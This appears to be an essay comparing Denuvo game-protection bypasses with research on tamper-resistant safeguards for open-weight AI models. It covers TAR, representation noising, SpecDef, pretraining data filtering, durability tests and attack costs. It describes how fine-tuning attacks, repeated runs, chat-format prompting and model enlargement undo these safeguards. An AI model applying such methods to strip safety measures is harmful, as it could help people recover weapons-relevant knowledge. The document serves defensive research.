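In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a demonstration of a way to bypass Denuvo without removing it. The method uses a hypervisor, which runs beneath Windows and controls the information that Windows and every other program receive about the machine. When Denuvo requests information from the processor as part of a check, the hypervisor intercepts the request and returns false data. Denuvo's code keeps running in the game, but everything it reads is consistent with a legitimate copy. Quaid Software's disk bypassed copy protection in the same way in the 1980s, by imitating the original disk.

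A cracker has to deal with every check in the game, while someone making a bypass has to deal only with the kinds of information the checks read, which are much the same from one game to the next. Blaukovitsch stressed in 2017 that crackers still had to work on each game by hand because they had no generic method, which the hypervisor has since given them. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* explains that reverse-engineering a game's protection takes months, whereas bypasses are much easier to develop.

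TechSpot reported that a team called DenuvOwO was releasing tens of bypasses a day. By April, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games*, users of a popular cracking forum were listing every Denuvo game as cracked or bypassed, except those for virtual reality headsets. A few games stayed protected longer than others, such as the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, which lasted days instead of hours.

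People who used a bypass had to lower their computer's defences. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* explains that they had to switch off the Windows features that isolate login details from the rest of the system and block drivers without a valid signature. The first versions of the bypass also required them to turn off Secure Boot. Users then installed a hypervisor written by strangers, which had more power over the machine than Windows did. An attacker who found a bug in the hypervisor could take over the computer almost without trace.

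The makers of the bypasses supplied a script for turning the protections back on and urged people to use it after each session. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the early versions and later clearly labelled the improved ones. A cautious pirate could wait for a proper crack, which needs none of these changes. A game could therefore be protected for a few hours against people willing to take the risk, and for longer against everybody else. An altered AI model has no comparable deterrent, because anyone who downloads one can run it with the same software as the original.

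Irdeto, the security firm that bought Denuvo in 2018, promised updated protection that wouldn't slow games down or run beneath Windows. According to HotHardware, Denuvo would likely look for unfamiliar hypervisors by reading processor identifiers, or by timing instructions that take longer when intercepted. It could also make games contact a server more often, and one unconfirmed report said that some would have to do so every 14 days. Stricter checks risk locking out honest players. Many ordinary PCs run Microsoft's own hypervisor for security, so Denuvo can't refuse to work whenever it finds one. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, believes that software running inside Windows will never reliably detect a program beneath it.

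Cracks also came faster. Voices38 cracked *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its launch day in May, and Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that five more of voices38's cracks came out on a single day in September. Denuvo sued that month and DenuvOwO shut down, but Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (2026) reported that cracks were still coming out. By late 2026 Denuvo faced one fewer source of bypasses but a more productive cracker, and publishers could no longer count on the long periods of protection they had from 2020 to 2025.

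### What an early crack costs a publisher

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much those windows were worth. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so he inferred sales from the numbers of user reviews and players.

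Volckmann checked whether anything about a game predicted how soon crackers would break it, because such a pattern could distort a comparison of cracked and uncracked games. If crackers went for the most popular games first, cracked games might sell better than uncracked ones even if piracy hurt their sales. If they instead went for weak games with careless protection, piracy would look more harmful than it is. According to heise's *Games*, neither price nor user ratings predicted how soon a game was cracked, and TechSpot reports the same for popularity, genre and style of play.

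If the date of a crack is effectively random, it works somewhat like an experiment. Suppose two games have each been out for three weeks, and one has just been cracked while the other has not. If nothing about the games influenced which was cracked first, then across many such pairs, any difference in later sales is probably an effect of the cracks.

Volckmann estimated that a crack in the first week costs a publisher about 20% of a game's revenue. A crack after six weeks costs about 5%, and one after twelve weeks costs close to nothing, mainly because most games have made nearly all their sales by then. TechSpot reports that he calculated Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average across all the games he studied.

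A rough curve through these figures halves the loss every three weeks:

L(t) ≈ 20% × 2^(−t/3),

where t is the number of weeks before the crack. It puts the loss at about 17% for *Rime*, which lasted five days, and 5% for *Inside*. *Rise of the Tomb Raider* would have lost almost nothing. A game that lasted 50 days, Denuvo's average for cracked games in 2017, would lose about 4%. But if half of the games lasted 5 days and half lasted 95, the average window would still be 50 days and the average loss would be about 9%. The early failures do most of the damage.

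The estimates depend on how well reviews and player counts track sales. The number of reviews could rise for reasons that have little to do with that week's revenue, for example if pirates who like a game tend to buy it later and then review it, or if a crack starts an argument about Denuvo that prompts existing owners to post reviews. Player counts can mislead too, because a discounted week with many new players may bring in less money than a quieter week at full price. An unmeasured trait, such as how carefully a studio applied the protection, might also affect both when a game is cracked and how well it sells.

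Every game in Volckmann's study had Denuvo, so he compared cracked games with uncracked ones and had no unprotected games to compare them with. Some people refuse to buy a game because it uses Denuvo, and a publisher would have to subtract those lost sales, along with Denuvo's fee, from what the protection saves. *The Witcher 3* was released without copy protection and sold extremely well.

Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo on a game for more than three months, since buyers dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Denuvo can be a success for publishers even if they later remove it. Several have removed it from games such as *Resident Evil Village* some time after release, though often after a crack was already available.

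### Many small losses or one large one

One pirate costs a publisher at most the price of a game, and nothing if that person would never have bought it. The loss becomes serious only when many customers use a crack during the weeks when they would otherwise be buying the game.

A single user may cause a disaster by making a biological weapon with a dangerous AI model, however many others do nothing wrong. The danger falls over time only if defences improve.

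Suppose defenders need D months after a model's release to protect the public from what it could help someone do, and the model's safeguards hold for W months. The public is exposed for

D − W months,

or not at all if W is at least as long as D. If D is 18 and W is 3, the exposure lasts 15 months. Suppose also that in each exposed month there is a 2% chance that somebody causes a disaster. Without safeguards, the chance of a disaster before the defences are ready is

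1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30%,

and with safeguards that last three months it is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

The same three months of protection would have saved a game publisher nearly all the revenue at risk, but they remove only a small part of the danger to the public. The danger in this example would disappear if the safeguards held for the full 18 months, although the safeguards would only postpone it if nobody improved the defences.

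### When a delay would help

A temporary safeguard is most useful against a danger that people can soon reduce, and computer security comes closest to that case. Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, about as long as the twelve weeks that matter to a game publisher. If a new model could find flaws that earlier tools had missed, a safeguard that held for a few months would let software companies find and repair many of them first. But the fixes help only once people install them, and hospitals and factories often run old software for years.

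A safeguard in published weights would also block defenders. A software company can't use a model to find flaws in its own software if the model refuses to look for them, so the model's developer would have to give trusted defenders access to an unrestricted version, probably on the developer's own servers.

Defenses against biological misuse take longer to prepare. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were facing, whereas defenders preparing for a model's misuse might have to guess. Measures that work against many pathogens are therefore a better use of a delay. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA could screen more of their orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. Both depend on funding and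 agreement as well as time. A game publisher benefits from a delay automatically because customers keep buying the game, but the public benefits only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Defenders would also need to know the shortest time the safeguard was likely to last, which Denuvo's record suggests would be difficult. The time before a Denuvo game was cracked ranged from zero to more than six months, and Volckmann found no trait of a game that predicted it. A publisher with twenty games can accept a few early cracks if the others hold, but if one model's safeguard fails in its first week, defenders who planned for a year are not helped by another model's safeguard lasting three years.

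They might not even learn that it had failed. The windows in Denuvo's record end when somebody publicly releases a crack or bypass, because a private one costs a publisher almost nothing. A person planning an attack with an AI model has a strong reason to keep a successful method secret, so the window that matters to the public could be much shorter than the recorded one.

To be useful, a dangerous model's safeguards would therefore have to hold for longer than defenders need to prepare, even in a bad case and against people who work in secret. Defenders would have to start preparing before the release or as soon as it happened. Falling training costs would also limit the value of the delay, since other people could eventually train an equally capable model without safeguards. People can remove current safeguards in minutes, which is far too little time for defenders to prepare.

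Keeping the model on the developer's servers for twelve weeks would give defenders a delay of known length, provided nobody stole the weights first. A safeguard that held for twelve weeks would let researchers and businesses get the weights immediately, but it would be worth relying on only if the developer had good evidence before the release that it would hold.

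## Training weights to resist modification

Publishers measure Denuvo's protection in days or weeks. People can remove the safeguards from today's open-weight models too quickly for that, so researchers usually count fine-tuning steps instead. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program shifts the weights slightly, so that the desired answers become more likely. If θ stands for all the weights, one step is

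θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

L is the loss, which is high when the model's predictions fit the examples badly. ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction.

### How researchers measure resistance

A safeguard's resistance to an attack a is

T(a) = the number of steps before the dangerous ability returns.

The smallest T(a) of any attack that somebody might try is what matters to the public. Nobody can test every such attack, so a safeguard's real resistance may be lower than any published figure.

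Training steps are easy to count but are a poor measure of the effort needed to remove a safeguard. Casper and colleagues list several alternatives, including computing power and the amount of training text, and note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If 1,000 steps cost $20, a safeguard that held for 100,000 steps would cost $2,000 to remove. That might deter a hobbyist, but one person could pay it and share the modified model with everyone else.

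Researchers test a model's ordinary abilities as well as its resistance to modification, both after the developer adds the safeguard and after an attack. A developer could make a model perfectly resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers, but the model would then be useless. Testing abilities after an attack shows whether the attacker has gained anything, since a model that answers questions about weapons is of little use if the attack has ruined its knowledge of chemistry.

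*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares such measurements with the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attacks. Qi and colleagues want designers of AI safeguards to be equally clear about which attacks their safeguards are meant to withstand.

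### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it could answer. *Representation Noising* (2024) cites evidence that the resulting safety mechanisms occupy a small proportion of the weights and "displace rather than replace harmful capabilities". A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a similar explanation for why a small amount of fine-tuning undoes them.

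Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which the developer trains a finished model further so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material but leave out the hazardous details. Random guessing gets about 25% of them right.

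On this test, fine-tuning seems to undo most of the effect of unlearning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. An unlearning method called RMU cut this to 31.2%, but after a series of fine-tuning attacks the average score rose to 64.9%.

The speed of the recovery suggests that the model still held the knowledge, although most of those attacks used biology texts that could have taught it the material afresh. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned a similar Llama model until it answered more than 60% of the biosecurity questions. The original model started at 48% and took about 10 steps at the fastest setting they tried. A version that had supposedly unlearned the material started at 20%,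 worse than guessing, and took about 20 steps. A different model, whose developers had filtered such material out of its training data, took about 126. Ten extra steps are hardly enough to learn expert biology from nothing, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned version's weights.

### Self-destructing models

If safety training leaves the knowledge in place, a developer can still try to make it hard to recover. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model so that it would adapt poorly to a harmful task.

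The paper assumes that weights will get out. Meta had tried to restrict access to its first Llama model, but somebody leaked it online. The paper also cites a researcher's argument that export controls on general-purpose models would fail because people could evade them in the same ways they pirate software. Henderson and his co-authors wanted a last layer of defence in the weights themselves.

Their target was economic. A self-destructing model succeeds if

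cost of adapting the model to the harmful task ≥ cost of starting from scratch,

while the model remains cheap to adapt to everything else. An attacker would then gain nothing from having the weights. The developer can raise the cost of adaptation by making the attacker collect more examples, or by making the training take longer.

Henderson and colleagues tried training a small language model, similar to Google's early model BERT, to resist modification. They wanted people to be able to train it to identify someone's profession from a text, but not their gender. Simply training the model to be bad at identifying gender did little to make it harder to adapt to that task. They got much better results by simulating the adaptation during training and adjusting the model to make the simulation fail. This largely blocked gender identification without harming profession identification. But the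 experiment blocked only one narrow task, and the model was far less capable than a modern chatbot.

### TAR's two loops

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first published in August 2024, applied the idea to a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its designers started with a conventional safeguard. For dangerous knowledge they used a form of unlearning that pushes the model's internal response to such text towards random values. They then trained the model to keep this safeguard under attack, in rounds that went roughly as follows:

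1. Take a copy of the current weights.
2. Attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning. This is the inner loop, which plays the part of the attacker.
3. Measure how far the attack has succeeded.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less well. This is the outer loop, which plays the part of the defender.
5. In the same adjustment, correct any damage to the model's other abilities.

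The designers ran 750 rounds for dangerous knowledge, drawing the simulated attacks from several kinds of training data. In symbols, they looked for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights the attacker ends up with, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived, and L_retain is low when the model still does well on harmless text. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. For biosecurity, the designers made the resistance coefficient four times as large as the other.

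L_retain has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖².

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The second penalises any difference between the model's internal activity on that text, h(θ), and its activity before the resistance training, h(θ₀).

Exact calculation of the outer adjustment would mean working out how a tiny change to the original weights affects every later step of the attack, which is very expensive. TAR uses a shortcut. It finds the change that would most improve the attacked copy and applies that change to the original:

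∇L_TR(attack(θ)) ≈ ∇L_TR(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ).

This works reasonably well if the attack hasn't moved the weights very far.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. The obvious choice is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When the designers tried this, the model learned to make the loss shoot up in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about each next word. If the model gives probability pᵢ to word i, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

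H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is highest when every word is equally likely. With L_TR = −H, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the 64 steps.

### What TAR resisted and what it cost

The designers tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Many differed from the attacks used in training.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Other knowledge: original model | Other knowledge: TAR |
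|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, the models still scored close to chance on the dangerous subjects, while every earlier method had lost most of its effect. The protection also lowered the models' scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A company choosing a model would notice a loss of that size and could pick a competitor's unprotected model instead.

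TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, a model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that TAR was weaker against some forms of fine-tuning that differed from its simulated attacks. TAR's designers expected they could patch such weaknesses as people found them, though the patches would help only later models.

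### Noise and sabotage

Representation noising, published three months before TAR, tries to remove harmful information that an attacker could recover by fine-tuning. As a model reads a text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. In a model that can answer a harmful question, these numbers contain information that helps it produce the answer. The training pushes these numbers towards random noise at each layer. It also makes the model worse at predicting harmful text while preserving its performance on harmless tasks.

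SEAM, a 2025 design, is closer to the original idea of self-destruction. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain that it links harmful and harmless training so that progress on one damages the other. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. When an attacker takes a step of size η on harmful examples, the loss on harmless ones changes by about

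−η |g_h| |g_b| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Normally the angle is such that the step does little harm to other abilities. SEAM trains the model to bring cos φ close to −1, so that the gradients point in opposite directions. The formula then gives a positive number, which means that each step towards the harmful ability makes the model worse at everything else. An attacker who kept going would end up with a willing but incompetent model.

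### The durability study

Qi and colleagues circulated their study in December 2024, four months after TAR appeared. The group included Henderson, a pioneer of the approach. They tested two later methods, TAR and representation noising, because the designers of both had stated clearly what attacks their methods were supposed to withstand. Their tests stayed mostly within those limits.

Representation noising was less robust than its designers' test suggested. In that test, a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, data and software, but randomly varied the order of the examples. They ran each attack five times, and in two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

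TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the designers' own attacks, which try to restore the model's biosecurity knowledge. The designers had reported that two failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the original model's score. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not false, but the designers had not repeated the attacks often enough to see the bad cases.

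An attacker can retry a failed attack as easily as someone can restart an Xbox One. An attack that works one time in five has about a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts. TAR's average score over many attacks was also misleading, because an attacker needs only one success. A safeguard that stops 25 attacks out of 26 has an excellent average, but the attacker will use the one that works. The 28 attacks in an early version of the TAR paper were less varied than they might seem, since 20 of them were versions of the same fine-tuning on the same collection of biology texts. That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the current one claims hundreds.

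Qi and colleagues also devised a way to tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. If a model has lost what it knew about a subject, training it on something else shouldn't bring that knowledge back. By this test, neither TAR nor representation noising had erased what it was supposed to erase. When the researchers fine-tuned the TAR model on the harmless material it was meant to retain, most of its biosecurity knowledge returned. With representation noising, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

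Qi and colleagues got around the protection in the first released version of the TAR model without retraining it. When they put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% of the biosecurity questions right instead of about 25%. A second version fixed this but was less likely to answer harmless questions about biology.

They also looked at why TAR sometimes worked. The first steps of some attacks changed the weights so much that they probably damaged the model, and an attack that avoided this instability recovered most of the knowledge. TAR's designers had noticed a similar weakness when they first chose their loss, but apparently had not removed it completely.

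Qi and colleagues allow that these safeguards may require more effort from an attacker in some cases, and that even a weak one could be useful if it stopped people from removing refusals by accident. In more recent tests, including those by Kuo and colleagues, TAR and later designs also failed against kinds of attack that their training did not include.

### TamperBench

Until 2026, designers mostly chose their own attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, put 21 open-weight models through the same nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 different settings, or

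21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 attempts.

They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and convincing answer. From each set of attempts they kept the most harmful result, provided the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excluded models that appeared very harmful after an attack but had lost most of their ability.

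Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and Mistral-7B-Instruct was among the most harmful. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 in a smaller set of tests, so its larger size did not protect it.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already protected. TAR had the clearest effect on the worst case, and CRL, a method that separates a model's internal responses to harmful and harmless text, had almost none:

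| Version | Worst-case harmfulness | General knowledge before attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR's lower harmfulness score is hard to separate from the damage it did to the model's general knowledge. About 8 points of the drop in the general-knowledge score came from answers in the wrong format, but most of the rest came from wrong answers. A model that knows less will also give less convincing help with harmful requests, which lowers its harmfulness score even if it never refuses.

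Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves, applying each to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but made no difference on the other two models. Four other methods, including self-degraded defence, produced scores within 0.04 of those with no defence on the two models with ordinary safety training. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' general knowledge to almost nothing and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

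The ordinary chat version of Qwen3-4B, a small model with none of these defences, averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, and the version without chat training averaged 0.84. That gap is slightly larger than the improvement from TAR. Routine differences in how companies train their models may therefore matter as much as purpose-built defences, although part of Qwen's lower score came from poorer answers.

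The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the training data. After they tuned one method, Booster, against this attack, it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it barely helped against a full-strength attack. An accident might look much like this weaker attack, for example if a company fine-tuned a model on customer messages without noticing that a few were abusive.

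Rosati and colleagues counted the steps each method took to pass 60% on the biosecurity questions, again at the fastest setting. RMU lasted about 23 steps, representation noising about 30 and TAR about 66. TAR resisted more than six times as long as the original model, but only for a small fraction of the 500 steps in its designers' tests. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers had confirmed resistance of at most several hundred steps for any method, while designers often report thousands.

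### Putting a speed limit on retraining

In 2026, Domenic Rosati, who had also worked on representation noising, and his colleagues took a more mathematical approach. They asked whether a developer could make all retraining slow, whatever the attacker was trying to teach the model.

The speed of training depends on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. If it curves gently, the training program can take large steps. If it curves steeply, a large step overshoots and makes the model worse, so the program has to take tiny ones. For simple gradient descent, the step size has to stay below

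η < 2 / C,

where C is the steepest curvature.

Rosati and colleagues noticed that a developer can raise C without changing any of the model's answers. For example, a toy model with two weights, u and v, could multiply its input x by both to output uvx. It returns x when u = 1 and v = 1, and also when u = 1,000 and v = 0.001. But in the second version, a small change to v affects the output a thousand times as much. If the loss is half the squared error and x is 1, then C = u² + v² near the right answer. C therefore rises from 2 to about 1,000,000, and the largest safe step becomes about 500,000 times smaller.

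Their method, SpecDef, does something similar to selected layers of a real model. It multiplies certain quantities in a layer by a large number α and cancels the effect with an extra layer. The change took less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on ordinary tests moved by no more than about one percentage point, so SpecDef avoids the loss of ability that made TAR unattractive. When Rosati and colleagues tried to fine-tune the models with standard methods, a large enough α made the models break down within a few dozen steps.

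SpecDef has two serious drawbacks. It blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, so a hospital couldn't adapt the model to its own records. It also fails against someone who understands it. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who makes the model about k times larger can reduce the obstacle from α to

α^(1/k).

Suppose retraining works normally once the obstacle is down to some tolerable level c. The attacker then needs

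k ≥ log α / log c.

If c is 100, an α of a million requires k = 3. The developer has to square α to double the attacker's k, so raising k to 6 takes an α of a trillion.

They confirmed this on a model with 360 million weights. With α at 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times larger, and with α at 10 million, about ten times larger. At the higher setting, the memory needed for training rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many people own a gaming PC that could handle that. Training a model ten times larger than one with hundreds of billions of weights would be beyond most individuals, though not beyond a government or a large company.

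The proof covers SpecDef and a broad class of other methods that slow retraining. Like the 2001 theorem on obfuscation, it rules out one kind of general solution and leaves others open. It doesn't apply to a method that actually removes the knowledge, since faster training would have nothing to recover. Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only against accidental damage to safeguards. For protection against determined attackers, they suggest looking at encryption and at hardware that can prove what it is running, an approach similar to the locks console makers use.

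### Rehearsing attacks before release

The record so far resembles that of copy protection. Designers announced a defence that had passed their own tests, and other people broke it with attacks the designers had not tried. TAR's designers misjudged which kinds of fine-tuning an attacker would use, much as Microsoft's engineers misjudged how hard it would be to record the first Xbox's key.

Unlike Microsoft and Denuvo, model developers can test a defence against thousands of attacks before release, because a program can run and score fine-tuning attacks without human help. A games publisher can hire a few skilled crackers for a few weeks, but it can't simulate the next year of work by everyone who might attack the game. TamperBench's 7,560 attempts needed only computing time. TAR also uses simulated attacks to build the defence.

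So far, simulated attacks have been better for exposing weak safeguards than for producing strong ones. A model trained against 64-step attacks learns to resist roughly that kind of attack, and Casper and colleagues observe that each existing method trains against only a narrow class of attacks. They suggest training against a more varied set, or starting this training earlier, while the model is still acquiring its knowledge.

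Few developers seem to test their open-weight models with hostile fine-tuning before release. To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so. These tests are useful because a developer who sees a safeguard fail within 60 steps can still keep the weights private.

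## Leaving the dangerous capability out of the model

Every protected copy of a film contains the film, and safeguards such as TAR similarly try to suppress knowledge that the model has already learned. If a developer instead removes text about a dangerous subject before training, an attacker has nothing to unlock and has to teach the model the subject. Presence is therefore the one premise of the five that a model developer may be able to make false. The strength of this protection depends on how hard the missing knowledge is to rebuild, as it does with a dongle that performs part of a program's calculation.

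### Filtering 400 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Other public experiments of this kind had used fewer than two billion. They wanted the models to lack expert knowledge of biology close to what is needed for a weapon.

Nobody could read all the training data, which EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the project, puts at over 400 million documents. The filter worked in two stages:

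1. A program searched each document for about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of the unwanted subjects. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those it rated as too likely to contain unwanted material.

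Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of those used in the main part of training. This removed many harmless documents too.

The biology part of WMDP, the usual test of such knowledge, is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than random guessing on that version, while their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading barely changed.

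### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles also did not accidentally restore any of the missing knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal response to harmful text.

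The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates training data selection and audits that give testers full access to the model among the most important techniques for managing these risks. The institute took part in the *Deep Ignorance* research, and it describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

A later test makes the 10,000 steps look less impressive. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same models with a different method in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The unfiltered model typically needed 125 steps to get 60% of its training questions right, and the filtered one needed 150. After an adjustment that took little compute and left all its answers unchanged, the filtered model also needed only 125. It still got fewer questions right than the unfiltered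 model when tested on ones it had not trained on (54% against 60%), though these are averages of only three runs.

Rosati and colleagues also proved that a model's lack of information cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Two people may know equally little Italian, but the one who speaks Spanish will learn it faster. Filtering clearly left O'Brien's models with less knowledge, but how much harder it made them to teach is now in dispute.

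### Coarser and finer filters

Anthropic, which keeps its most capable models on its own servers, has tried filtering too. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about such subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter removed

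(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model had known little to begin with, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what it lost.

They also found that a filter can perform well in tests but poorly in practice. Their most accurate classifier on test documents took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to double-check documents that a simpler one had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. A language model had written the test documents, and real web pages may have been harder to classify.

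OpenAI says it filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite a later finding that the filtering was ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers seldom publish how much they removed. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

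One possible reason for such failures is that a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

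The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power to about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, and did so more reliably than an unfiltered model.

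Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine while they were learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, using medical documents that the filter had removed:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ).

This is the fine-tuning rule from the previous section with the sign reversed, and c controls the strength of the push. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore its predictions to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone. The larger figure is still only 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Every protection that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed.

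### The price of teaching it again

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If renting a chip costs $5 an hour, the bill was

17 × 2 × $5 = $170.

That probably covers four separate attacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) read it that way in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* and put the cost of one attack at about $50.

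The upper limit for any safeguard is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as they used to attack it. At the same price per token, starting again would cost about

1,800 × $50 = $90,000.

The practical limit may be much lower, because an attacker can also look for a comparable model whose developer didn't filter the data.

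Both costs will fall. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that computing hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much for the same money each year, and that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given performance about threefold. Together these make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. Suppose a developer wants removal of a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 three years after release, to give other people time to prepare defences. At the faster rate, removal today would have to cost

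$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000.

If only hardware improves, the figure is

$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000.

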